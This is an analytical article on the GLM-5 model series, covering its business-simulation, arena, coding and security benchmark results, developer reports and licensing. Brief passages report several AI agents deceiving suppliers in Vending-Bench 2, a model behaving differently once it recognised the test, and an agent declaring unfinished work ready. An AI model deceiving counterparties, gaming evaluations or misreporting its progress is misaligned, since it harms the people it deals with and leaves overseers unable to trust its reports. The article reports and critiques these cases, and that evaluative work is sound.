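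A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the simulation automatically trims the context beyond 69,000 tokens, so GLM-5's 200,000-token window gives it no advantage. The agent has to rely on the note-taking and reminder tools that Andon Labs provides.

The table compares average final balances with $63,000, the amount Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

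| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $1,034 | 2% |
| GLM-4.7 | $2,377 | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| GLM-5 | $4,432 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | $5,634 | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
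| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

Every model started with $500, and GLM-5 made a profit of $3,932, more than double GLM-4.7's $1,877. GLM-5 closed about four fifths of the gap between GLM-4.7 and Opus 4.5, compared with half on Z.ai's own chained programming tasks.

Each average on the public leaderboard comes from only five runs, and the top ten models have margins of error between 5% and 19% of their balances. If GLM-5's margin was about 15%, or roughly $670, its lead over GLM-4.7 is probably real, but the $535 gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance. So could the $150 gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

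By September 2026 the best models had far overtaken GLM-5 on Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second after six runs, behind GPT-6 Astra, which earned three and a half times as much as GLM-5. Z.ai's models also improved quickly, with GLM-5.2 earning nearly twice as much as GLM-5. Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones by about 111 days on this test.

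### What a shop can and can't show about software

An agent that runs a shop for a year has to keep a goal in view, record what it has learned and recover when a plan fails, as does a programming agent on a long project. Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year. GLM-5's result is therefore reasonable evidence that it can work sensibly for longer than GLM-4.7.

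The best models also found goods at low prices, either by bargaining hard or by looking for better suppliers, but bargaining has little to do with programming. Mistakes also have different consequences, since a bad order costs the shop some money and the agent can order something else next week, while a badly designed database may cause trouble in every later part of a program.

Results on Vending-Bench 2 don't follow programming ability very closely. Gemini 3 Pro earned more than Opus 4.5 but scored lower on both versions of SWE-bench, by 12.5 points on the multilingual one. Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5, although it had the highest score in the comparison on FrontierCode 2.0. A company choosing a model to write software would learn more from GLM-5's 52.3% on the chained tasks than from the $4,432 it earned on Vending-Bench 2.

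A model may also behave differently if it realises that the shop isn't real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes this happening to Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model from Anthropic. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

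Fable's suspicions were partly correct, since the published rules mention dishonest suppliers and sudden refunds. But a model that plays cautiously because it suspects a test may earn less than one that treats the shop as real. The ranking therefore reflects both how well models plan and how they respond to an artificial situation.

An agent can reach a high balance dishonestly, because the score rewards any behaviour that brings in money. Andon Labs found in September that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up past prices to use in bargaining and misled suppliers about agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and made this a written policy. These findings concern other companies' models, so they don't show whether GLM-5 earned its money honestly.

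### A food truck that failed with good notes

In FoodTruck Bench, another business simulation, the agent runs a food truck for 30 days. AI-Radar reports that GLM-5 lasted 28 days and came fifth. It took in more money than Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($11,965 compared with $10,753) and wasted less food, but the business failed because GLM-5 spent 67% of its revenue, about $8,000, on staff.

GLM-5 correctly diagnosed every problem, saved 123 notes and used 82% of the available tools, but then did not act on its analysis. These figures seem to come from a single run, so they may not be typical. They are consistent with Z.ai's admission after the chained tasks that its model needs to get better at correcting itself over long tasks.

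The agent already had the right answer in its notes, so better memory wouldn't have saved the food truck. A programming agent could fail the same way on a long project. It might note that the refund code ignores discounts, put off the repair, and build three more features on the faulty code.

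## An anonymous trial, public votes and developers' reports

Programmers were using GLM-5 for their own work five days before Z.ai released it under its own name. On 6 February 2026, OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, listed it as a free model called Pony Alpha without naming its maker. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* reports that the model processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. A 20-call request to a coding agent uses roughly 800,000 tokens, so 40 billion would be enough for about 50,000 such requests, though many people probably just chatted.

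OpenRouter had offered models under anonymous names before. Quasar Alpha turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Sherlock Alpha was Grok 4.1 Fast. Pony Alpha also appeared in coding tools such as Kilo Code, whose maker warned that the provider logged prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. Z.ai therefore got a trial of its servers and a large sample of real requests in return for the free service.

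### How users identified the model

Pony Alpha's identity did not stay secret for long. Kilo hinted that it was an evolution of a popular open-source model and that regular users might "recognize its DNA". Some prompts even produced replies that identified the model as GLM.

*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a blog post from 8 February, gives better evidence. Its author tested the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because companies' tokenizers differ and rarely change. The API reports how many tokens each request contains, including any hidden instructions. Subtracting one request's count from another's removes the hidden instructions from the result. If "hello" gives 2,014 tokens and "hello elephant" gives 2,018, "elephant" takes four tokens.

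The author sent Pony Alpha 17 pieces of text and compared the token counts with those from known tokenizers. GLM-4's matched on 16, compared with 11 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 10 each for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. A 15-digit number took nine tokens in both Pony Alpha and GLM-4, but 15 in Qwen2.5 and five in the other two. The only mismatch with GLM-4 was a row of three emoji, which might mean that Z.ai had slightly updated its tokenizer. The method can identify a model's family but not its version, so the author relied on reports of a coming release to conclude that Pony Alpha was probably GLM-5.

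### What the guesses are worth

According to a "preliminary statistic" that Z.ai later published in the *GLM-5* report, 25% of users guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek, 10% Grok "and the rest GLM-5". The rest is 45%, so GLM-5, the correct answer, was the most common guess.

The GLM-5 Team calls the feedback "pure and unbiased" and writes that the anonymous release let it "transcend geopolitical biases". Hiding a model's name does help, because users who don't know the maker can't let low expectations of a Chinese model, or high expectations of Anthropic, affect their verdict. But nearly half of those counted had worked out the maker, and another 20% thought it was DeepSeek, which is also Chinese. Because about two thirds believed they were using a Chinese model, the trial was a poor test of prejudice against one.

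A quarter of users took GLM-5 for an unreleased Claude. This is also limited evidence of its quality, because people guess partly from release schedules. *Identifying Pony Alpha* considered OpenAI and Anthropic unlikely because both had just released models, and looked instead at companies that were due to release one. Z.ai doesn't say how many people guessed, how it collected the answers, or whether they came before or after the tokenizer test.

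Even with perfect secrecy, the trial would have had other problems. The users chose to try a free model and brought their own tasks and harnesses, and anyone who was disappointed could leave without telling Z.ai. No second model was tested on the same tasks, and the only summary of the results comes from Z.ai. The trial is good evidence that many programmers wanted to try Pony Alpha and that some liked it, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeded.

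### Blind votes on Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, does provide a comparison. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the names. Arena then rates the models so that the differences between their ratings match the votes as closely as possible. It uses the same scale as GDPval-AA, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

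On the day of its release, GLM-5 had a text rating of 1,452, making it the highest-rated open model and 11th overall, according to an Arena post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Z.AI launched GLM-5, new open-source model on chat and APIs* (2026). It led GLM-4.7 by only 11 points, so voters would be expected to prefer its answer about 52% of the time. On GDPval-AA, where agents produce finished work, its expected win rate against GLM-4.7 was 77%. Z.ai had aimed GLM-5 at long technical tasks, so it isn't surprising that ordinary conversation hardly improved.

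Arena had no result for code yet and asked people to keep voting. Six days later, the *GLM-5* report ranked the model first among open models in both text and code, and "overall on par" with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In its post, Arena had compared the model's text answers with those of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.5.

By March, GLM-5 was eighth in code with a rating of 1,445 and 21st in text with 1,455, according to CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026). It was still the highest-ranked open model in both. Its text rating had hardly changed since February, so it presumably fell ten places because newer models rated higher.

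CodeSOTA reports that GLM-5 trails the leading model by 6.7% in code and 3.1% in text. These percentages are misleading because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. The gap in code is about 100 points, so the leader should win about 64% of votes against GLM-5. In text the gap is about 46 points, and the leader should win about 57%.

### Why a vote can't judge an afternoon's work

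A person who votes on code usually sees two small web pages and clicks around in each. If a page should do four things and one doesn't work, a voter who tries two at random has a 50% chance of missing the fault. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5 often left projects nearly finished. It met 76% of the requirements in the HTML tasks but completed only 39% of the projects. Votes based on appearance and first impressions would tend to hide that weakness.

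Voters also leave before the code has to change, so they don't see the problems caused by a bad early decision, such as storing only discounted prices in the online shop. To judge a task of several hours fairly, a voter would have to use both programs for days and then ask for changes. A high rating in code is therefore decent evidence that GLM-5 makes attractive, working pages from a short request, but little evidence of how well it handles the long tasks Z.ai built it for.

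### What developers reported

Developers' accounts cover more realistic work, but most of the tasks were still short. Kilo's *MiniMax 2.5 vs. GLM-5 across 3 Coding Tasks* compares GLM-5 with M2.5, another new Chinese model, on three TypeScript programs. One task was to find and fix eight bugs in a working program. The agents ran for up to 23 minutes at a time without human help.

GLM-5 scored 90.5 out of 100 and M2.5 scored 88.5, a difference too small to rank the models over three tasks. Kilo preferred GLM-5's architecture and tests, but found that M2.5 followed the instructions more closely. GLM-5 took 44 minutes in total and M2.5 took 21, so a programmer waiting for the result might well prefer M2.5. Kilo offers both models to its users, so it had no obvious reason to favour either.

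Rudra Sarker used GLM-5 in nearly the opposite way, to help with planning. *Evaluating GLM Coding Plan and GLM-5 Through Real-World System Design* (Sarker, 2026) describes work on systems for coordinating disaster response, distributing aid, and keeping a digital wallet usable offline. Before any code was written, Sarker had the model define the parts of each system, divide the work into testable steps, and look for ways the design might fail.

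In one case Sarker deliberately gave GLM-5 contradictory priorities for distributing aid. The model pointed out the conflict, proposed a way to decide, and explained how each choice would affect the rest of the system. It also kept to earlier design decisions when Sarker returned to a conversation hours or days later, whereas GLM-4.7 had trouble staying consistent. The harness helps by resending the conversation, but the model still has to use what it receives.

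Sarker's complaints are milder. GLM-5's documents needed their headings and spacing fixed by hand, its explanations were sometimes too long, and simple tasks didn't justify its higher cost. Sarker's account gives no running times and doesn't describe a finished system. It appeared only nine days after GLM-5's release, too soon to learn whether the designs held up. It supports the claim that GLM-5 plans better than GLM-4.7 when an engineer directs the model throughout.

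Other early users were less impressed. The Hugging Face article reports mixed results from informal tests and complaints that GLM-5 had worse "situational awareness" than Claude. It describes the model as good at carrying out instructions but perhaps a less thoughtful collaborator. That fits the food truck simulation, in which GLM-5 diagnosed its problems but failed to act on them.

A later account, *You can replace Claude or Codex with a Chinese model/harness*, is more useful in one respect, because it follows a job through to deployment. It describes using GLM-5.2, in Z.ai's ZCode, to write an administration program for an existing system. The model had a list of requirements, an earlier version written by Claude, and permission to run any command without asking. After one to two hours, it reported that the first version was ready. Deployment "failed miserably", and getting the program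 running took several more hours, on and off. This is only one project, and GLM-5.2 is newer than GLM-5, but the account shows why an agent's own report that it has finished is weak evidence.

### The Game Boy emulator

The longest job in GLM-5's launch publicity was building an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a program that lets a computer run games made for Nintendo's old handheld console. GLM-5's developers say the run lasted more than 24 hours.

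An emulator is a sensible choice for such a demonstration because it has to reproduce the console's processor, graphics, sound and timing, and a small error in the emulated processor can break a game much later. But a video of a running game can't show whether the sound is slightly wrong, whether other games crash, or how many earlier attempts failed. Several good emulators are also open source, so a model that writes one "from scratch" may have trained on similar programs.

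In May, *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) presented a graded test based on almost the same task. The agent has to write the emulator in the programming language Rust and make it run in a web browser. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies and so has an interest in showing that careful tests are worth paying for.

The grading relies on the console having no clock or other source of randomness, so pressing the same buttons at exactly the same moments produces the same game. Yang and colleagues recorded the button presses for parts of several games, such as the first few levels. They feed each recording to the new emulator and to Mesen2, an established one, and compare the pictures frame by frame. An enemy that moves one frame too late counts as an error, even though a person watching a video would not notice.

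Other tests check the hardware's behaviour and the sound, but the replays count the most, according to Epoch AI. Yang and colleagues warn that a ranking on this one task may not reflect general skill at software engineering. Still, a score from such a test would be much better evidence of the quality of GLM-5's emulator than footage of a game is. Without a score, the demonstration suggests that GLM-5 can keep working on a hard program for a long time, but it doesn't show how good the program was.

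### Do agents make developers faster?

Developers' impressions can be wrong even when they are honest. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

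Those models were already old when GLM-5 appeared, and the result may not apply to newer agents or to people working on unfamiliar code. The more lasting lesson is that developers can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so a developer's feeling that GLM-5 saved an afternoon is poor evidence on its own, though it may be right.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents had improved. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This made the results unreliable, but it also suggests that a growing number of programmers no longer wanted to write certain code by hand.

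In December 2025, Ruanqianqian Huang and colleagues published a study in which they observed 13 experienced developers working with agents and surveyed another 99. These developers liked agents and found them productive, but they kept control of the design and used their own expertise to direct and check the work. The study covers the commercial agents of 2025, and neither it nor METR's trials tested GLM-5. Huang's participants had already moved beyond vibe coding in Osmani's sense before Z.ai adopted the slogan, and they had done so by reviewing code, which Z.ai's definition leaves out.

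## What GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.4 did on longer tasks

Two months after releasing GLM-5, Z.ai acknowledged a weakness that short tests can't reveal. It wrote in its repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, that earlier models, including GLM-5, apply familiar techniques for quick gains and then plateau, and that "giving them more time doesn't help." This is a serious admission because Z.ai had designed GLM-5 for long tasks. But the company was introducing a replacement, GLM-5.1, so it had a reason to stress the old model's faults.

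Z.ai released four new versions of its main model between April and November 2026. All are about as big as GLM-5, so size can't explain their gains.

| Version | Launch in 2026 | Base model | Context window, tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | Probably GLM-5's | 200,000 | At launch, MIT licence |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Same size, modified attention | 1 million | At launch, MIT licence |
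| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | GLM-5.2's | 1 million | 25 August, Z.ai's own licence |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Similar size, new design | 1 million | Promised after safety work |

### Which versions share a base

Z.ai has confirmed a shared base model only for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.1 probably has the same base model as GLM-5. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) calls it a post-training refinement of GLM-5. Z.ai published no technical report for GLM-5.1, so DeepLearning.AI's *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* says only that the model appears to keep GLM-5's architecture and pretraining.

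GLM-5.1's scores are consistent with more training on agent work on an unchanged base model. It got 31.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 30.5% for GLM-5, so it seems to have gained little factual knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks in a terminal, the score rose from 56.2% to 63.5% in the Terminus-2 harness.

GLM-5.2 is a less clean comparison because Z.ai changed its attention mechanism and made its context window five times as long, which almost certainly took more training on long texts. Some of its gains may come from that training rather than from practice at tasks.

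Some sources give these models 753 or 754 billion parameters, while Z.ai's repository lists 744 billion for GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2. The difference is roughly the size of one layer, so the higher figures probably include the extra layer that drafts tokens in advance.

### How GLM-5.1 sped up a database

Z.ai supported its claims for GLM-5.1 with three long runs. In the first, the model had to write a vector database, which stores texts or images as lists of numbers and finds the ones closest to a query. The model started with an outline of a Rust program and had to fill in the empty functions. It could compile, test and time its code as often as it liked. The database had to answer as many queries per second as possible while finding at least 95% of the true closest matches.

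VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* describes the run, which took 655 iterations and more than 6,000 tool calls:

| Stage | Main change | Queries per second |
|---|---|---:|
| Iteration 90 | Searches only the most promising groups of vectors, stored at half the size | 6,400 |
| Iteration 240 | Ranks candidates roughly with 8-bit numbers, then re-ranks them with 16-bit ones | 13,400 |
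| End of the run | Adds further levels of grouping and faster arithmetic | 21,500 |

Z.ai calls this curve a staircase. The model makes small adjustments to one design for a while, then changes the design, and speed rises sharply. When a change pushed accuracy below 95%, GLM-5.1 identified the cause and adjusted the settings. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, a speaker stresses that the run included many failures.

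The gains slowed as the run went on. Speed roughly doubled in the 150 iterations after iteration 90, but rose only another 60% over the remaining 415. Z.ai's summary, "The longer it runs, the better the result", is true of this run, but most of the benefit came in the first half.

VentureBeat compares the final speed with Claude Opus 4.6's 3,547 queries per second, which it describes as a performance ceiling. But that was the best result from a 50-turn session, and GLM-5.1 made over 120 times as many tool calls. The sixfold lead shows that a long run can beat a short one, but not how fast Opus 4.6's database would have been after 6,000 calls.

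Lou, a leader at Z.ai, wrote on X that agents could do about 20 steps at the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 could do 1,700. GLM-4.7 had already got through a year of Vending-Bench 2, which takes thousands of messages, so these figures can't simply be the number of steps a model can take. It is harder for a model to keep making useful progress than to keep taking steps.

### The same limit for every model

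The second test, KernelBench Level 3, is better evidence because the models had the same limit. In each of its 50 problems, the agent has to make a complete machine learning model run faster on an Nvidia H100 chip without changing the model's output, and can take up to 1,200 turns. The score is the geometric mean of the speedups, which limits the influence of a few very large ones. For example, speedups of 2 and 8 have a geometric mean of 4, while their ordinary average is 5.

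GLM-5's code ran at 2.6 times the original speed, GLM-5.1's at 3.6 times and Opus 4.6's at 4.2 times. GLM-5.1 closed about two thirds of the gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6, and was still improving after 1,000 turns.

VentureBeat reports that GLM-5 "leveled off early", but according to Conffab's summary of the curves, the older models plateaued at around 800 runs. If a run here is a turn, GLM-5 kept improving for about two thirds of the available time. Claude Opus 4.5 also plateaued, according to the summary, so this was not unique to Z.ai's models.

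In the third run, GLM-5.1 spent eight hours building a Linux-style desktop that works in a web browser. It added a file browser, a terminal, a text editor, a system monitor and some games, and kept refining their appearance and behaviour. This task is much closer to building a complete product than the other two tests are, but it has no score.

An agent speeding up a database can measure performance after every attempt and discard any change that makes it worse. An agent building an online shop has no comparable measure of whether the shop handles refunds sensibly. Z.ai lists self-evaluation without a numeric measure as an unsolved problem, along with abandoning unproductive approaches sooner and staying coherent over thousands of tool calls. The two measured tests are good evidence that GLM-5.1 is better at sustained optimisation, but much weaker evidence of how well it designs software.

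The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* points out that Z.ai ran all three demonstrations itself. In outside tests, GLM-5.1 earned 27% more than GLM-5 on Vending-Bench 2 but did no better on SWE-rebench's short repairs. That would make sense if the new training mainly helped on long runs.

### GLM-5.2 and a million tokens

GLM-5.2 extended the context window to one million tokens, so an agent can keep far more code, logs and reasoning in context before its harness has to remove anything. To make this practical, Z.ai had every four layers share one indexer, the component that selects which 2,048 earlier tokens the main attention uses. Z.ai reports that this method, IndexShare, cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at the full context length.

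The saving is so large because the indexer's work grows with the length of the text, while the rest of the model's work hardly changes. Let x be the indexers' work divided by everything else. With a quarter of the indexers left, a reduction of 2.9 times means:

(1 + x) ÷ (1 + x/4) = 2.9

This gives x ≈ 6.9, so the indexers would have taken up nearly 90% of the computation at one million tokens. At 200,000 tokens, x would be a fifth as large, and computation would fall by a factor of only about 1.8. GLM-5's context window was therefore too short for most of the benefit.

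Z.ai also trained GLM-5.2 on longer work, such as deep research, deploying code and complex debugging. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, attempts became so long that Z.ai had to divide them into pieces, which made it awkward to compare each attempt with a group average. This was one reason Z.ai switched to using a second model that estimates how well an attempt is going.

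GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 62.0% for GLM-5.1, so it failed half as many tasks. Outside testing reported in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) confirmed most of this gain, with a score of 78% on the same benchmark, up 16 points. The rise on SWE-bench Pro was much smaller, from 58.4% to 62.1%.

GLM-5.2 also wrote far more to get these results, using about 43,000 output tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Unlike GLM-5.1, it improved a lot on academic questions, gaining 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Longer reasoning and further training of the base model may each explain some of that improvement. The gains from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 are real, but they don't cleanly measure how much practice on long tasks can add.

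The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its own tests in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had described GLM-5 as comparable to GPT-5.2 in February, based on its eight benchmarks. CAISI used different tests, but its result suggests that Z.ai's comparison was premature, since the series took two more versions to reach that level.

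### GLM-5.3's gains from post-training alone

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, but for longer, in more varied environments and with more reinforcement learning. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one task in which the model gets a machine learning engineer's working files. The model must find out why a training program has slowed down, fix it, and prove that the fix doesn't make the results worse.

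Such tasks need a more flexible check than unit tests, so Z.ai used AI agents as graders. It built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and used the grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This check would catch a grader that passes everything, but it might not catch one that misses subtle faults.

Z.ai advertises a 50% improvement on its internal Z.ai Code Bench, where GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting. If the 50% is a relative gain at that setting, GLM-5.2 completed about 23%, and the difference is 11 or 12 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29.5% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 completed 39.5%.

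The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on public tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain, points | Relative gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 7.2 | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 515% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long software tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 20.7 | 45% |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 14% |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 7.3 | 9% |
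| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 30.0 | 123% |

The same change of model produced a relative gain of 9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 515% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Version 2.1 had become too easy to show much of the improvement, while the 515% is inflated because GLM-5.2 had solved almost nothing in version 3.0. The gains in points, more than 20 on both Terminal-Bench 3.0 and DeepSWE, are more informative. Agents had up to ten hours per task on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and up to six on DeepSWE, and the size of both gains suggests that GLM-5.2's base had a lot of unused potential for long tasks.

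There is some outside support from FrontierSWE, a test run by the company Proximal on difficult software projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws but hadn't expected it to get so much better at exploiting them. A single malformed input can be enough to find a flaw, but using the flaw to take control of a program usually takes several steps that depend on one another. It isn't surprising that a model trained on long tasks got better at this.

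Z.ai and more than ten security teams, including teams from Tsinghua University and Tencent, also tested Z.ai's models on real software such as operating systems and browser engines. 第一财经's August article on *GLM-5.3* reports that they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. The work began with GLM-5.2, so the total doesn't measure GLM-5.3 alone, and it is unclear how much the human experts contributed. Z.ai has been reporting the vulnerabilities to China's national vulnerability databases so that developers can fix them.

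On ExploitGym, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks in "two hours" and Kimi K3 solved 36. Z.ai calculated the time from each model's usual speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so two hours allows GLM-5.3 about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 290,000. An analysis by the Italian firm noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, interprets this as equal token budgets, but Z.ai's footnote seems to describe unequal ones. Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks in six hours, when it would have had about 860,000 tokens. With a similar number of tokens, then, GLM-5.3 solved 50% more tasks than Kimi K3, not almost three times as many.

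### Delayed weights and a new licence

Because of these abilities, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a safety evaluation with outside security partners. It had promised to release the weights within about two weeks of the launch and did so after 11 days. A delay gives developers time to fix flaws that Z.ai has reported, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without its safeguards. CAISI had made the same point about GLM-5.2, which would help develop exploits even with its safeguards in place.

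GLM-5.3 also has its own licence. According to noze, it follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for businesses that let others run or fine-tune the model. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion in any 12 months, they must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

This hardly affects most users, who can still run, change and sell the model. But it could stop a large cloud company from offering GLM-5.3, which would leave smaller customers with fewer hosts. It also means the licence doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, although the weights are open. Z.ai kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters. By 2 September users had downloaded Flash nearly five times as often as the full model.

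### GLM-5.4's repeated layers

Z.ai changed the model's design in GLM-5.4, which uses a Loop Transformer. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, passes each token through every layer once, while a Loop Transformer passes it through some layers several times. For example, a model with ten layers that runs its middle six three times runs 22 layers of computation (2 + 18 + 2) but stores the weights of only ten. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, but each token takes longer to process unless the model saves time elsewhere.

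According to 罗 (2026) in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, the launch announcement puts GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, at the level of models with two to three trillion. 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, points out that the only figures supporting this at launch came from a model with 30 billion parameters. A method that works at that size may well work in a model 25 times as large, but Z.ai would need results from GLM-5.4 itself to prove it.

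东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026) reports that early testers preferred GLM-5.4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters. Like the Pony Alpha feedback, and for the same reasons, these opinions can't replace scores. In *GLM-5.4*, Willison (2026) gave GLM-5.4 his usual informal test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle. The result was "not great" and looked similar to GLM-5.3's. Willison also noticed a stark change in drawing style between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base, so further training can apparently change a model's drawing style.

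GLM-5.4 also accepts images, which could help with the unfinished features that GLM-5 tended to leave in web projects. An agent that can see a page is more likely to notice a missing button or overlapping text. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) lists image input among the main additions.

Z.ai opened GLM-5.4's API on 2 December, nine days after launching the model to subscribers. It had planned to do a safety evaluation first. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) repeats the comparison with much larger models but cites no benchmark scores and doesn't mention the weights. Z.ai has promised to release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" but has given no date.

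*智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.ai's management expects to launch GLM-5.5 in December, with about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base. There was no sign of it by 5 December. Z.ai argued in August that its existing base was still far from its limit. That may be true, but the plan suggests that the company doesn't expect further training of that base to be enough to keep up with its rivals.

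### Four versions of one index

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index seems to offer a simple way to track the series. GLM-5 scored 50 in February and GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, so it might look as if two new versions had added a single point. But GLM-5's score comes from ten tests and GLM-5.2's from a harder set of nine. Only scores in the same row of this table are comparable:

| Tests in the index | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
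|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten tests, early 2026 | 50 | 51 | | |
| Nine tests, June | | 40 | 51 | |
| Nine tests, August | | | 53 | 60 |
| Nine tests, October | | | | 32 |

GLM-5.1's score fell from 51 to 40 between versions of the index, and GLM-5.3's fell from 60 to 32, although neither model changed. Within each row, the newer model scored higher than its predecessor, by one point, then 11, then seven. These gains can't be added up, because a point doesn't represent the same improvement in every version of the index. They also can't be converted into percentages of progress since GLM-5, because the later index versions in the table don't include that model.

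Most of the ten tests were too short to be affected by a plateau after hundreds of turns, so GLM-5.1's one-point gain doesn't contradict Z.ai's claims about its long runs.

### Standing in December 2026

In August, GLM-5.3 was level on the index with the best open model, Kimi K3, and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* shows that the index still included older public tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

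The October version is much less flattering. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. GLM-5.3 scored 32, tying with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the lead among models whose weights were already public. But 杨 (2026) notes in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that even Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored higher, at 36. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due by 4 November, so GLM-5.3 has probably lost its share of the open-weights lead.

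The gap widened partly because the rivals are newer, with Opus 5.5 replacing Opus 5. The tests also changed. Private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, and it includes FrontierCode 2.0, which rejects code that a project's maintainer would refuse. Companies can't train on private answers, so the drop could mean that GLM-5.3's public scores overstated its general ability, or that the new index gives more weight to work the model does poorly.

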